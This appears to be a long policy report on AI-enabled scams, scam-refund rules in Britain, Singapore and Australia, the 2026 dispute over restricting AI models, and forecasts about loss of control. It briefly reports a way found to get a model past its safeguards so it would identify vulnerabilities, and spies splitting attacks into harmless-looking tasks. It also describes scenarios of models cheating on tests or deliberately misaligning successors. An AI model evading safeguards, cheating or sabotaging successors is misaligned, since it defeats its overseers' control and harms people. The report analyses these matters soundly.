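To test whether message filters could catch romance scams, the researchers generated 250 conversations that imitated the early part of one, had experts review a sample, and ran the conversations through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. None of the tools correctly identified any of them. Meta's tool caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgency, whereas a romance scammer's early messages look like those of a kind friend.

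### Which parts of a scam AI makes cheaper

The interviews explain why these groups are interested in AI. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust with them. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology or managed the other staff.

| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What criminals still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Researching people and writing varied first messages | Phone numbers and social media accounts |
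| Building trust | Translation, drafting replies and running several chats at once | Staff to supervise the chats and choose whom to pursue |
| Impersonation | Face swaps in short video calls, and cloned voices | Recordings of a real person, or a believable false identity |
| Taking the money | Little so far | Skilled staff, a fake investment site, and a victim who can pay |
| Laundering it | Little so far | Bank or cryptocurrency accounts, and people to move the money |

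AI translation may do the most to increase the number of possible victims. Workers told the researchers that ChatGPT let them write fluently in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, so a group no longer has to find workers who speak the victim's language. Impersonation gets more publicity, but the FBI's data show only small losses from some forms of it. Reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, were just over $5 million in 2025.

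The stages that AI doesn't make cheaper limit the total gain. If AI did all the work of the 87%, the remaining 13% could support at most 7.7 times as much business per person (1 ÷ 0.13). The real gain would be smaller, because senior staff cost more and each can deal with only so many victims. Insiders said that groups hand a victim over to their most skilled people before asking for large sums, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work.

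As of 2025, the researchers had found no group that had automated the whole process. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. That may already have changed, since AI prices have been falling. A group that replaced its workers with AI would also no longer need a compound that police could raid.

However convincing a scam conversation is, the criminals still need somewhere to receive the money. The people who deceived Arup needed five bank accounts that could receive millions of dollars, which a deepfake could not provide. AI might help criminals open accounts with forged documents, but each account gives a bank a chance to notice something odd, such as a new customer receiving several huge transfers in a week. Cryptocurrency reduces that chance, and it was involved in 74% of the losses in AI-related complaints, compared with 54% of all losses reported to the FBI. But many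 victims who pay in cryptocurrency first have to move money out of an ordinary bank account, and the bank can delay that payment and ask what it is for.

Speed matters because lost money is hard to recover. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim got nothing back. A call-back also protects households less well than firms. The accountant who described her employer's payment check had herself lost money to a fraudulent advertisement on social media. Her employer has a second person to make the call, but someone shopping alone at home doesn't, and a fake shop has no genuine number to ring. The last practical check is often made by the bank or payment company. Its willingness to check depends partly on whether the law requires it to refund victims.

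## Who pays for a scam: the rules in Britain, Singapore and Australia

Britain makes banks refund most people whom scammers trick into sending money. Singapore and Australia instead make companies pay only if they failed to do something the rules required.

A simple case shows the difference. A scammer calls a woman using an AI clone of her son's voice. Pretending to be him, the scammer says he has caused a car accident and needs the equivalent of US$20,000 for a lawyer today. She logs in to her bank and sends the money (roughly £15,000, S$26,000 or A$30,000) to an account in her own country, and the scammer empties it within the hour.

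### Britain: two banks split the refund

British banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because the customer approves the payment herself. Until October 2024, her refund depended largely on whether her bank had signed a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) reports that in 2023 firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%.

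Refunds for scam victims have been compulsory in Britain since 7 October 2024. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between British accounts. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay the refund, and then collects half the cost from the bank that received the money.

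The bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024) lowered that cap from the £415,000 it had originally confirmed, partly to protect payment firms' finances. A bank can also refuse a claim that comes more than 13 months after the last payment, or one from a customer who invented the scam or was grossly negligent. A customer who ignored a specific warning that a payment was probably a scam might have been grossly negligent, but the bank has to prove it. If a customer's circumstances made her especially vulnerable to the scam, the bank can't refuse her claim for gross negligence or deduct the £100.

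The woman in the example would probably get £14,900 back, with each bank paying £7,450. She would get nothing under the rule if she had sent the money abroad, or had moved it to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and paid the scammer from there. The phone company that carried the call owes nothing in any of these cases.

### Singapore: a refund only if somebody broke a duty

Singapore developed its rules after a wave of phishing in which about 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million (Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams*, 2023). The Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and gives specific duties to banks, larger payment firms and mobile operators (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams*, 2024). For example, banks must alert customers to outgoing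 payments and watch for suspicious ones, and mobile operators must filter out scam texts.

Fintech News Singapore describes the order of liability as a "waterfall". If the bank failed to meet a duty, it pays. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator didn't, the operator pays. If both did what the framework requires, the customer bears the whole loss.

The woman would get nothing under this framework, even if her bank had failed to send an alert, because she authorised the payment. The telecoms regulator, IMDA (2023), describes the framework as covering "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams". She could only ask her bank for a goodwill payment, which is at the bank's discretion, according to GASA's *Singapore’s Shared Responsibility Framework*. She might have had a claim if the scammer had texted her a link to a fake bank page, collected her password and moved the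 money himself.

Phishing made up only 13% of scam cases in Singapore in the first half of 2023, according to omy.sg's *MAS reveals new anti-scam effort*. Singapore has tried to protect victims of other scams before they pay. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe they are being scammed. This helps only if a relative or the bank alerts the police in time.

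### Australia: duties for online platforms too

Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, but most of its duties don't start until 31 March 2027. In May 2026, the Australian Treasury (2026) named banks, telecoms firms and major digital platforms as the first businesses the framework will cover. They will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), a law firm, reports that businesses can be fined up to A$50 million per breach and that victims can sue for damages.

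The detailed codes were still drafts when the government consulted on them in May and June. GASA's *Australian Scam Prevention Framework* counted more than 30 controls in an earlier draft from November 2025. That draft left out dating apps and online marketplaces, which are big omissions because romance scams can start on dating apps and fake sales on marketplaces.

Fines do not go to victims. The government has proposed automatic compensation for losses below A$3,000 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but the woman lost ten times that. She would first have to complain to her bank or phone company. She could then go to Australia's financial complaints body, which will hear such cases from March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). She might recover money if the phone company had let through a call that faked her son's number, or if the bank had missed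 obvious warning signs. If both had taken reasonable steps, she would probably get nothing.

If the scam happened today, she would have to rely on older law and her bank's goodwill. That law has some force, since a regulator has already won a A$35 million penalty from a bank for failures in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

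| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2024 | December 2024 | Mostly from 31 March 2027 |
| Losses covered | Payments the customer was tricked into sending | Payments a thief made after phishing | Scams involving a regulated business |
| Who pays | Sending and receiving bank, half each | Bank, or else mobile operator, if it broke a duty | Any regulated business that broke a duty |
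| Main limits | £85,000 cap, £100 excess, gross negligence | No refund if both companies met their duties | Automatic refund proposed only below A$3,000 |
| Who escapes | Telecoms firms and online platforms | Online platforms | Dating apps and marketplaces, in the 2025 draft |
| The woman's refund | About £14,900 | None | Depends on showing a failure |

### What happened to losses

Britain has the best evidence, because its regulator commissioned an independent review. Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms and compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023. After adjusting for the summer peak in scams, it estimated that losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

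Some published refund rates are higher because they leave out claims that the rule doesn't cover. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of eligible losses over the first 18 months. In its response to the review, the regulator gives 97% and doesn't explain the difference. The 88% figure counts losses above the cap and below the excess as unpaid, which may account for some of the gap. For a victim who doesn't yet know whether her claim is eligible, the 65% average is more useful. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms keep records differently.

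Frontier Economics also estimated whether the rule was worth its cost:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured scam losses | +73 |
| Similar fall assumed for scams not yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scam payments abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Payment firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Total | −4 to +8 |

The table leaves out the extra refunds, worth £39 million a year, because they move money from banks to victims without changing the total. The regulator had earlier estimated that delayed and interrupted payments cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that would put the total between −£29 million and +£2 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true balance is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule and because the table also leaves out victims' distress. That is plausible,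 but the financial case is close to break-even.

### Whether the rule caused the fall

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it had an effect is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

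Some of this may be regression to the mean, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next. But the pattern also fits the change in incentives. A bank signed up to the old code refunded about £68 of every £100 its customers lost, while the bank that had opened the scammer's account generally paid nothing. If the customer's bank now refunds £88 of an eligible £100, the receiving bank covers half, so each pays £44. That is more than the receiving bank used to pay, and more than a customer's bank paid if it used to refund only £17. One firm outside the old code told Frontier Economics that the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

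Other things changed at about the same time. More firms began checking payees' names in October 2023 and October 2024. At the end of October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule began, a change in the law let British banks hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Several firms said they would have invested in fraud controls even without the refund rule.

The improvement may not have lasted either. UK Finance, which represents the banks, reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025 (PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026)). They then rose 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million (Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026)).

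Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 rise to the delay before scams are counted. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take 18 months to report it, so many of the 2025 claims came from scams that predate the rule. Delay is a weaker explanation for 2026, when cases rose by 25% and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which buyers usually notice soon after the goods fail to arrive. UK Finance also counts payments abroad and by larger companies, so some of the growth may be in scams the rule doesn't cover. The regulator's count of eligible claims was 6% lower in early 2026 than in the previous summer.

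Australia's reported scam losses show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to at least A$2.03 billion in 2024, before Parliament had passed the framework. They then rose to A$2.18 billion in 2025, according to a National Anti-Scam Centre figure cited in The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026). If the framework had started in January 2024, its supporters might have credited it with the 26% fall.

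### The controls that companies add

A payee name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It helps when a scammer claims to be a known company but uses an account in another name. It would not help the woman if her "son" gave her the account holder's real name and said this was his lawyer.

A payment delay gives her time to ring her son on his usual number. Banks told Frontier Economics that in risky cases their staff often have to talk to the customer before she will reconsider, which they call "breaking the spell". Singapore's rules also impose a 12-hour wait after someone sets up a new digital security token, so a thief with a stolen password can't immediately make high-risk changes to the account.

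Receiving banks look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. This check doesn't depend on how convincing the scammer's phone call was. Catching the money at the receiving bank matters because sending firms have recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

Telecoms firms can block some impersonation attempts before they reach anyone. Singapore requires organisations that send texts under a name, such as a bank's, to register that name. IMDA (2023) reported that scam-text cases fell by 70% in the three months after the register became compulsory. Telecoms firms can also block calls from abroad that display a local number. Neither measure stops a scammer with a cloned voice from calling on an ordinary mobile phone, although the unfamiliar number might make the recipient suspicious.

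Online platforms can verify advertisers, for example by checking whether a company promoting investments has a licence to sell them. Britain's refund rule gives them no reason to, because they don't share the cost of refunds. Yet Business Quarter reports that 58% of British APP cases in early 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecoms networks, and that each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants both industries to have stronger duties and perhaps contribute money. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost, but it is hard to see why a bank should refund the victim of a fake advertisement while the company that sold the space keeps the fee.

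The British regulator plans to publish data on which platforms scammers use. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), it was also due to start consulting on changes to the refund rule this month and will decide on them in May 2027.

### Objections to refunds

Many payment firms predicted that customers would become careless if they expected a refund, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). So far there is little sign of this. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and far fewer because the customer was lying. But banks also say the negligence exception is hard to use, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers are careful. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025. The rest couldn't have become careless because of it, so the prediction will be better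 tested if more people learn about the rule.

The rule burdens some small payment firms more than others. Total refunds across the industry did not change, because lower losses cancelled out the higher refund rate. For most firms in the review, refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three firms had larger increases, one of them equal to 2.6% of revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, but it could study only the first year.

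Delays to honest payments are harder to measure. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every million payments are scams, and that a bank's system catches 80 of them but also stops 0.5% of honest payments. It would delay about 5,000 honest payments, or more than 60 for every scam it caught. Banks can delay fewer honest payments by holding only large payments to new recipients. Use of Faster Payments, Britain's main system for online transfers, has kept growing, so the delays have not put many people off. But that growth doesn't show how much the delays harm the people affected, such as a buyer whose house deposit arrives a day late.

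The most serious objection is that criminals will move to payments the rule doesn't cover. British losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule began. Most people Frontier Economics interviewed thought at least some fraud had moved. Australia's broader duties might leave fewer gaps, but a scammer could still choose a platform or payment method outside them.

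### Why nobody has to prove that AI was used

In Britain, the bank asks whether somebody deceived the customer into paying. The rule covers every APP scam "regardless of the character or methods of the fraud itself". In Singapore, the main questions are whether a thief used phished details and whether the companies met their duties. In Australia, the question will be whether a business took reasonable steps. The woman's claim would be the same if the caller had been a skilled mimic.

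The rules therefore don't depend on AI's role in scams, which is unclear from the loss figures. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports that UK Finance blames AI for making these scams easier to commit, but no bank has to establish whether a scammer used AI before paying a refund. The rules also don't need rewriting when voice cloning improves.

AI can still affect the result indirectly. A British bank will find it harder to prove gross negligence if the voice would have fooled almost anyone. In Australia, steps that are reasonable today may look inadequate once cloned voices are common. Singapore's framework is the most exposed to better AI, because it protects people whose details were stolen but not those persuaded to pay, for example by a convincing clone of their son's voice.

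## Restricting AI models or protecting their targets: the policy dispute of 2026

Stronger logins, disconnected controllers and refund rules all reduce harm without restricting any AI model. In June 2026, the US government tried restricting models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two for almost three weeks and pressured OpenAI into limiting the first release of another. The journalist Derek Thompson and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had been arguing about such measures weeks earlier, so that summer's events are a fair test of each side's arguments.

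### Thompson's case for extraordinary action

The argument goes back to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. The essay recommends resilience and rejects nonproliferation.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the best pieces he had seen about AI. He agreed that the economy still looked normal, with unemployment under 5% and employment rising even among radiologists. He then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. Cars changed the world without improving themselves, he wrote, but an AI that writes its own code might build a better AI, which might build a better one still.

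According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he supports restriction because he thinks AI, unlike earlier technologies, can develop dangerous abilities that even its makers did not expect. On this reasoning, nobody can prepare a defence against an ability that nobody has predicted, so the government may have to stop a company from selling the model. Thompson wrote that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" of this kind.

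He did not spell out the regulations, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they had to work out what his view would require. The risk of surprise is also a better argument for testing models before release than for banning them. It supports a ban only if the tests find an ability that defenders can't cope with in time. Some defences work against surprises too. For example, keeping a refrigeration controller off the internet protects it from remote attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet.

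### The reply, step by step

Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it has three features: it acts on harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Their argument against relying on such measures has four steps:

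1. Restriction does not hold for long. Nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. The methods are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.
2. Restriction therefore buys little time, and a government that wants more has to keep tightening. It would need licences for new models, then limits on open weights, and perhaps limits on paid access to closed models too.
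3. Resilience works whatever the source of the attack. After self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage, defenders responded with safer operating systems, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws. They did not restrict access to computers.
4. Governments neglect resilience because it needs many actors to cooperate. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to work together and owners have to act. Restriction needs only the executive branch, and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

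*AI as Normal Technology* also explains why the two don't expect AI companies to prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from one for a phishing email, because the harm comes from how the attacker combines the email with the other parts of the attack. The spies who used Claude in 2025 exploited this weakness by splitting their attacks into jobs that each looked harmless.

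The history Narayanan and Kapoor cite is a less certain guide. They point out that fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual input to make it fail, have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and that free access to them mainly helped defenders. But a fuzzer doesn't carry out a whole break-in, as GPT-6.2 Astra has since done on AISI's simulated network. Defenders also benefit only if someone repairs the flaws, and open-source maintainers are already far behind on repairs.

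Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" during the change. They also concede that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Both they and Thompson accept some restriction, so they disagree mostly about what governments should rely on.

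### What the June restrictions achieved

On 2 June, after the reply appeared, President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Just Security, it provided for a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would work together on software flaws, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.

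Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered the company to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to Fortune (2026). Fable returned for everyone on 1 July.

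The withdrawal probably kept nothing useful from attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not affect. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the restriction did not delay attackers at all, which is a worse result than Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale, but the government's letter gave no details that would support a different account.

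The order did hinder defenders. American organisations that were using Mythos to look for flaws lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign ones for longer. Before Fable returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that a model that won't look for bugs is less useful to the people who fix them.

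OpenAI's case was milder. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports OpenAI's objection that government vetting of users should not become a long-term norm. RANE also warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors. A staged release is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because early users can repair their own systems before everyone gets the model. But this advantage is temporary, as GPT-6.2 Astra has already solved the AISI range that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. To keep the same protection, a government would have to hold back each new model.

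American policy did tighten quickly. Within a month of an order that promised voluntary review, the government had forced one company to withdraw its models and pressed another to hold some back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the scheme amounted to compulsory preapproval. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), officials reportedly completed the review framework in August but did not publish it. This resembles the escalation in the second step of the reply, although the government lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days.

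A badly designed restriction doesn't show that every restriction would fail. The Commerce Department's order had all three features of an extraordinary measure, but a law could set out who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also supports one, and suggests that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model. If that is right, the episode is weak evidence of what a government could achieve if it were mainly trying to prevent misuse.

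### A developer restricts its own model

Moonshot tried a different kind of restriction in October, announcing that it had removed cybersecurity material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new open-weight model, including from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. InternetUA, summarising Reuters, reports that the company did not want to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of AI's hacking ability. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

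Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering and 33% for its predecessor. The filtering therefore removed 9.5 percentage points from what would have been a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth.

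The filtering could have a larger effect on an attack where several steps all have to work. If an attack had four steps, and the model's chance of success at each one equalled its test score, the model would complete the attack 67% of the time without the filtering and 43% of the time with it. Its predecessor would complete it about 1% of the time. An attacker who can retry a failed step loses less from the filtering than these figures suggest.

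The weights became public on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train the missing material back into the model. Moonshot can't prevent this or recall the copies, so how long the filtering protects anyone depends on how much retraining costs.

The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main factual point, because people can now download a model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor, even though its maker tried to limit that ability. But it also counts against part of their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which opposes nonproliferation measures such as removing dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and beneficial uses) and considers nonproliferation infeasible to enforce. Moonshot did filter its model, and says it kept the general coding skills. InternetUA reports that China had just proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware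 or search automatically for flaws, so interest in limiting these abilities is not confined to the United States.

### What a delay of six months is worth

A supporter of restriction can reply that months are valuable if defenders use them. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability, although the gap later shrank. How much defenders could do in six months depends on the kind of defence:

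| Defence | Pace so far | Share completed in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Taking exposed controllers off the internet | 71% of exposed Danfoss controllers in France within four days | Most of them |
| Patching the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported | About 23 a week, with nearly 4,500 waiting | About 13% |
| Replacing operational technology | Once every 10 to 15 years | 3–5% |

Building resilience is slow where it means replacing machinery. In an April newsletter, the Institute for Security and Technology asked whether it was too late for essential services to rely on "secure-by-design", the principle that manufacturers should build security into their products. Even if every controller sold from tomorrow were secure, at least half of those in use in five years would be ones already installed today.

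This is a good objection to waiting for better equipment, but it only weakly supports restricting AI models. A six-month delay covers at most a twentieth of the replacement cycle. Disconnecting old machinery is quicker and more useful, and owners can do it without any delay to AI models.

A delay also helps only if owners start work before attackers have the model. The clinic from the model of loss shows why. It loses $100,000 a year before attackers use AI, and $1 million a year afterwards unless it adds the control, which cancels the increase. Suppose that the control takes six months to install, and ignore its price:

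| Situation | Loss over five years |
|---|---|
| No delay, clinic starts work now | $950,000 |
| Six-month delay, clinic starts work now | $500,000 |
| Six-month delay, clinic waits until attackers have the model | $950,000 |

The delay cuts the clinic's losses nearly in half if the clinic uses the time to prepare. If it waits, its losses are low for six months but high for the next six while it installs the control, and it ends up no better off.

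Past behaviour suggests that many owners would wait. Even after the attack on French refrigerators, too few owners elsewhere in Europe disconnected their controllers before the second wave. A government that delays a model should therefore use the time to send people to disconnect and repair equipment, because publishing more advice is unlikely to be enough.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience partly means recovering from attacks and learning from them, which is tolerable when the loss is spoiled food but much less so if an attacker uses AI to make a biological weapon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Both estimates assume efforts to reduce the risk. Without those efforts, the estimates rise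 above 20%.

The study defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which are very different outcomes. The self-spreading programs of the early 2000s did more than $100 billion in damage, by Healey's estimate, and the internet recovered. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of permanent harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such numbers altogether, because there are no similar past events to base them on. They also argue that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so companies that make synthetic DNA can help by screening their orders. Resilience in this sense includes preventing harm as well as recovering from it. But screening can fail, and there may be no second chance after a pandemic starts. A few months' delay could therefore be valuable against biological attacks, even if it would be worth little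 for refrigeration controllers.

It remains unclear how likely such an attack is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out a real biological attack with AI, and that informed people still disagree about the danger. Loss of control would also be irreversible. Most cyberattacks do less lasting damage, though some of it can't be undone either. UnitedHealth could rebuild its systems, but it can't make the stolen records private again.

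The case for restriction therefore varies with the harm. A developer might reasonably remove detailed help with pathogens from a public model but keep its ability to find software bugs, because far more people need help finding bugs for legitimate work.

### When the two approaches help or hinder each other

Restriction and resilience work well together when the restriction is short and defenders have a specific job to do in the meantime. Project Glasswing did this by giving defenders the model before the public. The June executive order also combined the two, because the clearinghouse could help owners fix flaws while officials reviewed the models that might exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to this kind of arrangement, as long as it doesn't replace repairing the weak systems.

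The approaches conflict when attackers and defenders need the same tool, because a government can't encourage the release of powerful open models and also keep their capabilities from spreading. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, but its filtering also makes the model worse at this work. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends promoting open models and making AI widely available for defence, but acknowledges that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

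Restricting AI models takes little public money away from protecting targets such as water utilities, because companies and their customers bear most of the cost of a restriction. Skilled people are harder to find than money. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic transferred staff from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards, and it later promised the government dedicated teams for joint work. Some of those people might otherwise have checked bug reports or written patches.

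Competition for political attention is harder to judge. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to restrict models, and it took effect the same day, while the Klobuchar-Schiff bill on water security needs a majority in both houses of Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth step would predict this contrast, but it doesn't show that restricting models distracted Congress from the bill. The EPA's attempt to regulate water security failed in 2023, long before the government restricted any of these models.

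Alarm about powerful models may even have helped resilience, since it led to an executive order that also created the clearinghouse. But a clearinghouse mainly passes on information. A village waterworks with one operator also needs money and staff, and providing those to tens of thousands of small systems would require an act of Congress.

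## How the argument compares with concern about loss of control and extinction

The dispute over Fable was about people misusing an AI model, but many AI safety researchers worry more about what the model itself might do. They can accept the whole case for basic defence and still rank it below preventing loss of control, which they think would be far worse than any amount of fraud or sabotage.

### Why a rare outcome might come first

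This ranking follows the model of loss, in which expected loss depends on both probability and damage. Human extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is an expected loss of over eight million lives. Nobody could recover or learn from it, and people who also count future generations put the damage far higher.

The best-known account of how people might lose control of AI is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which each AI model helps to build the next one and to align it, which means getting it to do what its developers intend. The models become more powerful and less trustworthy, until one deliberately makes its successor even less aligned than it is.

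In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers loss of control possible but not likely. He argues that today's models fail in ways connected to the task they were given. A model might cheat on a test, for example, but it does not pretend to take the test while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. If that remains true, developers can use one model to watch another without much fear that the two will conspire. But Barak thinks that once AI does most AI research, misalignment will either grow or shrink with each generation of models, and he can't rule out that it will grow.

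### A forecast for 2027

Concerns about loss of control and extinction were easier to dismiss as speculative when AI capable of replacing its own developers seemed far away. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather use AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

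Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined many test results into one score and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. It put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. The AI Futures Project's figure for AI's own contribution follows from those two numbers:

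speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The 80% figure is the weakest part. METR called it a guess, and if the true share were 40%, the result would be about 1.4. METR's estimate of the total speed-up also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. METR concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its study leaves out the evidence for this.

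Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast with several simpler methods, most of which give a date between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would affect every method that uses it. The forecasters published quickly and say the modelling may contain mistakes, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

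Their forecasts have also moved a lot within one year:

| Date | What the AI Futures Project wrote |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts were only slightly shorter than before |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 |

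The first three entries come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Forecasters should revise their views on new evidence, but a model that was so wrong within three months could be wrong again, in either direction.

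The forecast does much to weaken one reason for putting cybersecurity first, Manheim's argument that cyber harm is nearer. If there is a substantial chance of such AI before 2028, both kinds of harm might come within the next few years. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and expecting extinction also requires believing that people would lose control of such systems and could not regain it. Lifland and colleagues do believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an industry-wide pause.

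### A sceptic's reply, written a year earlier

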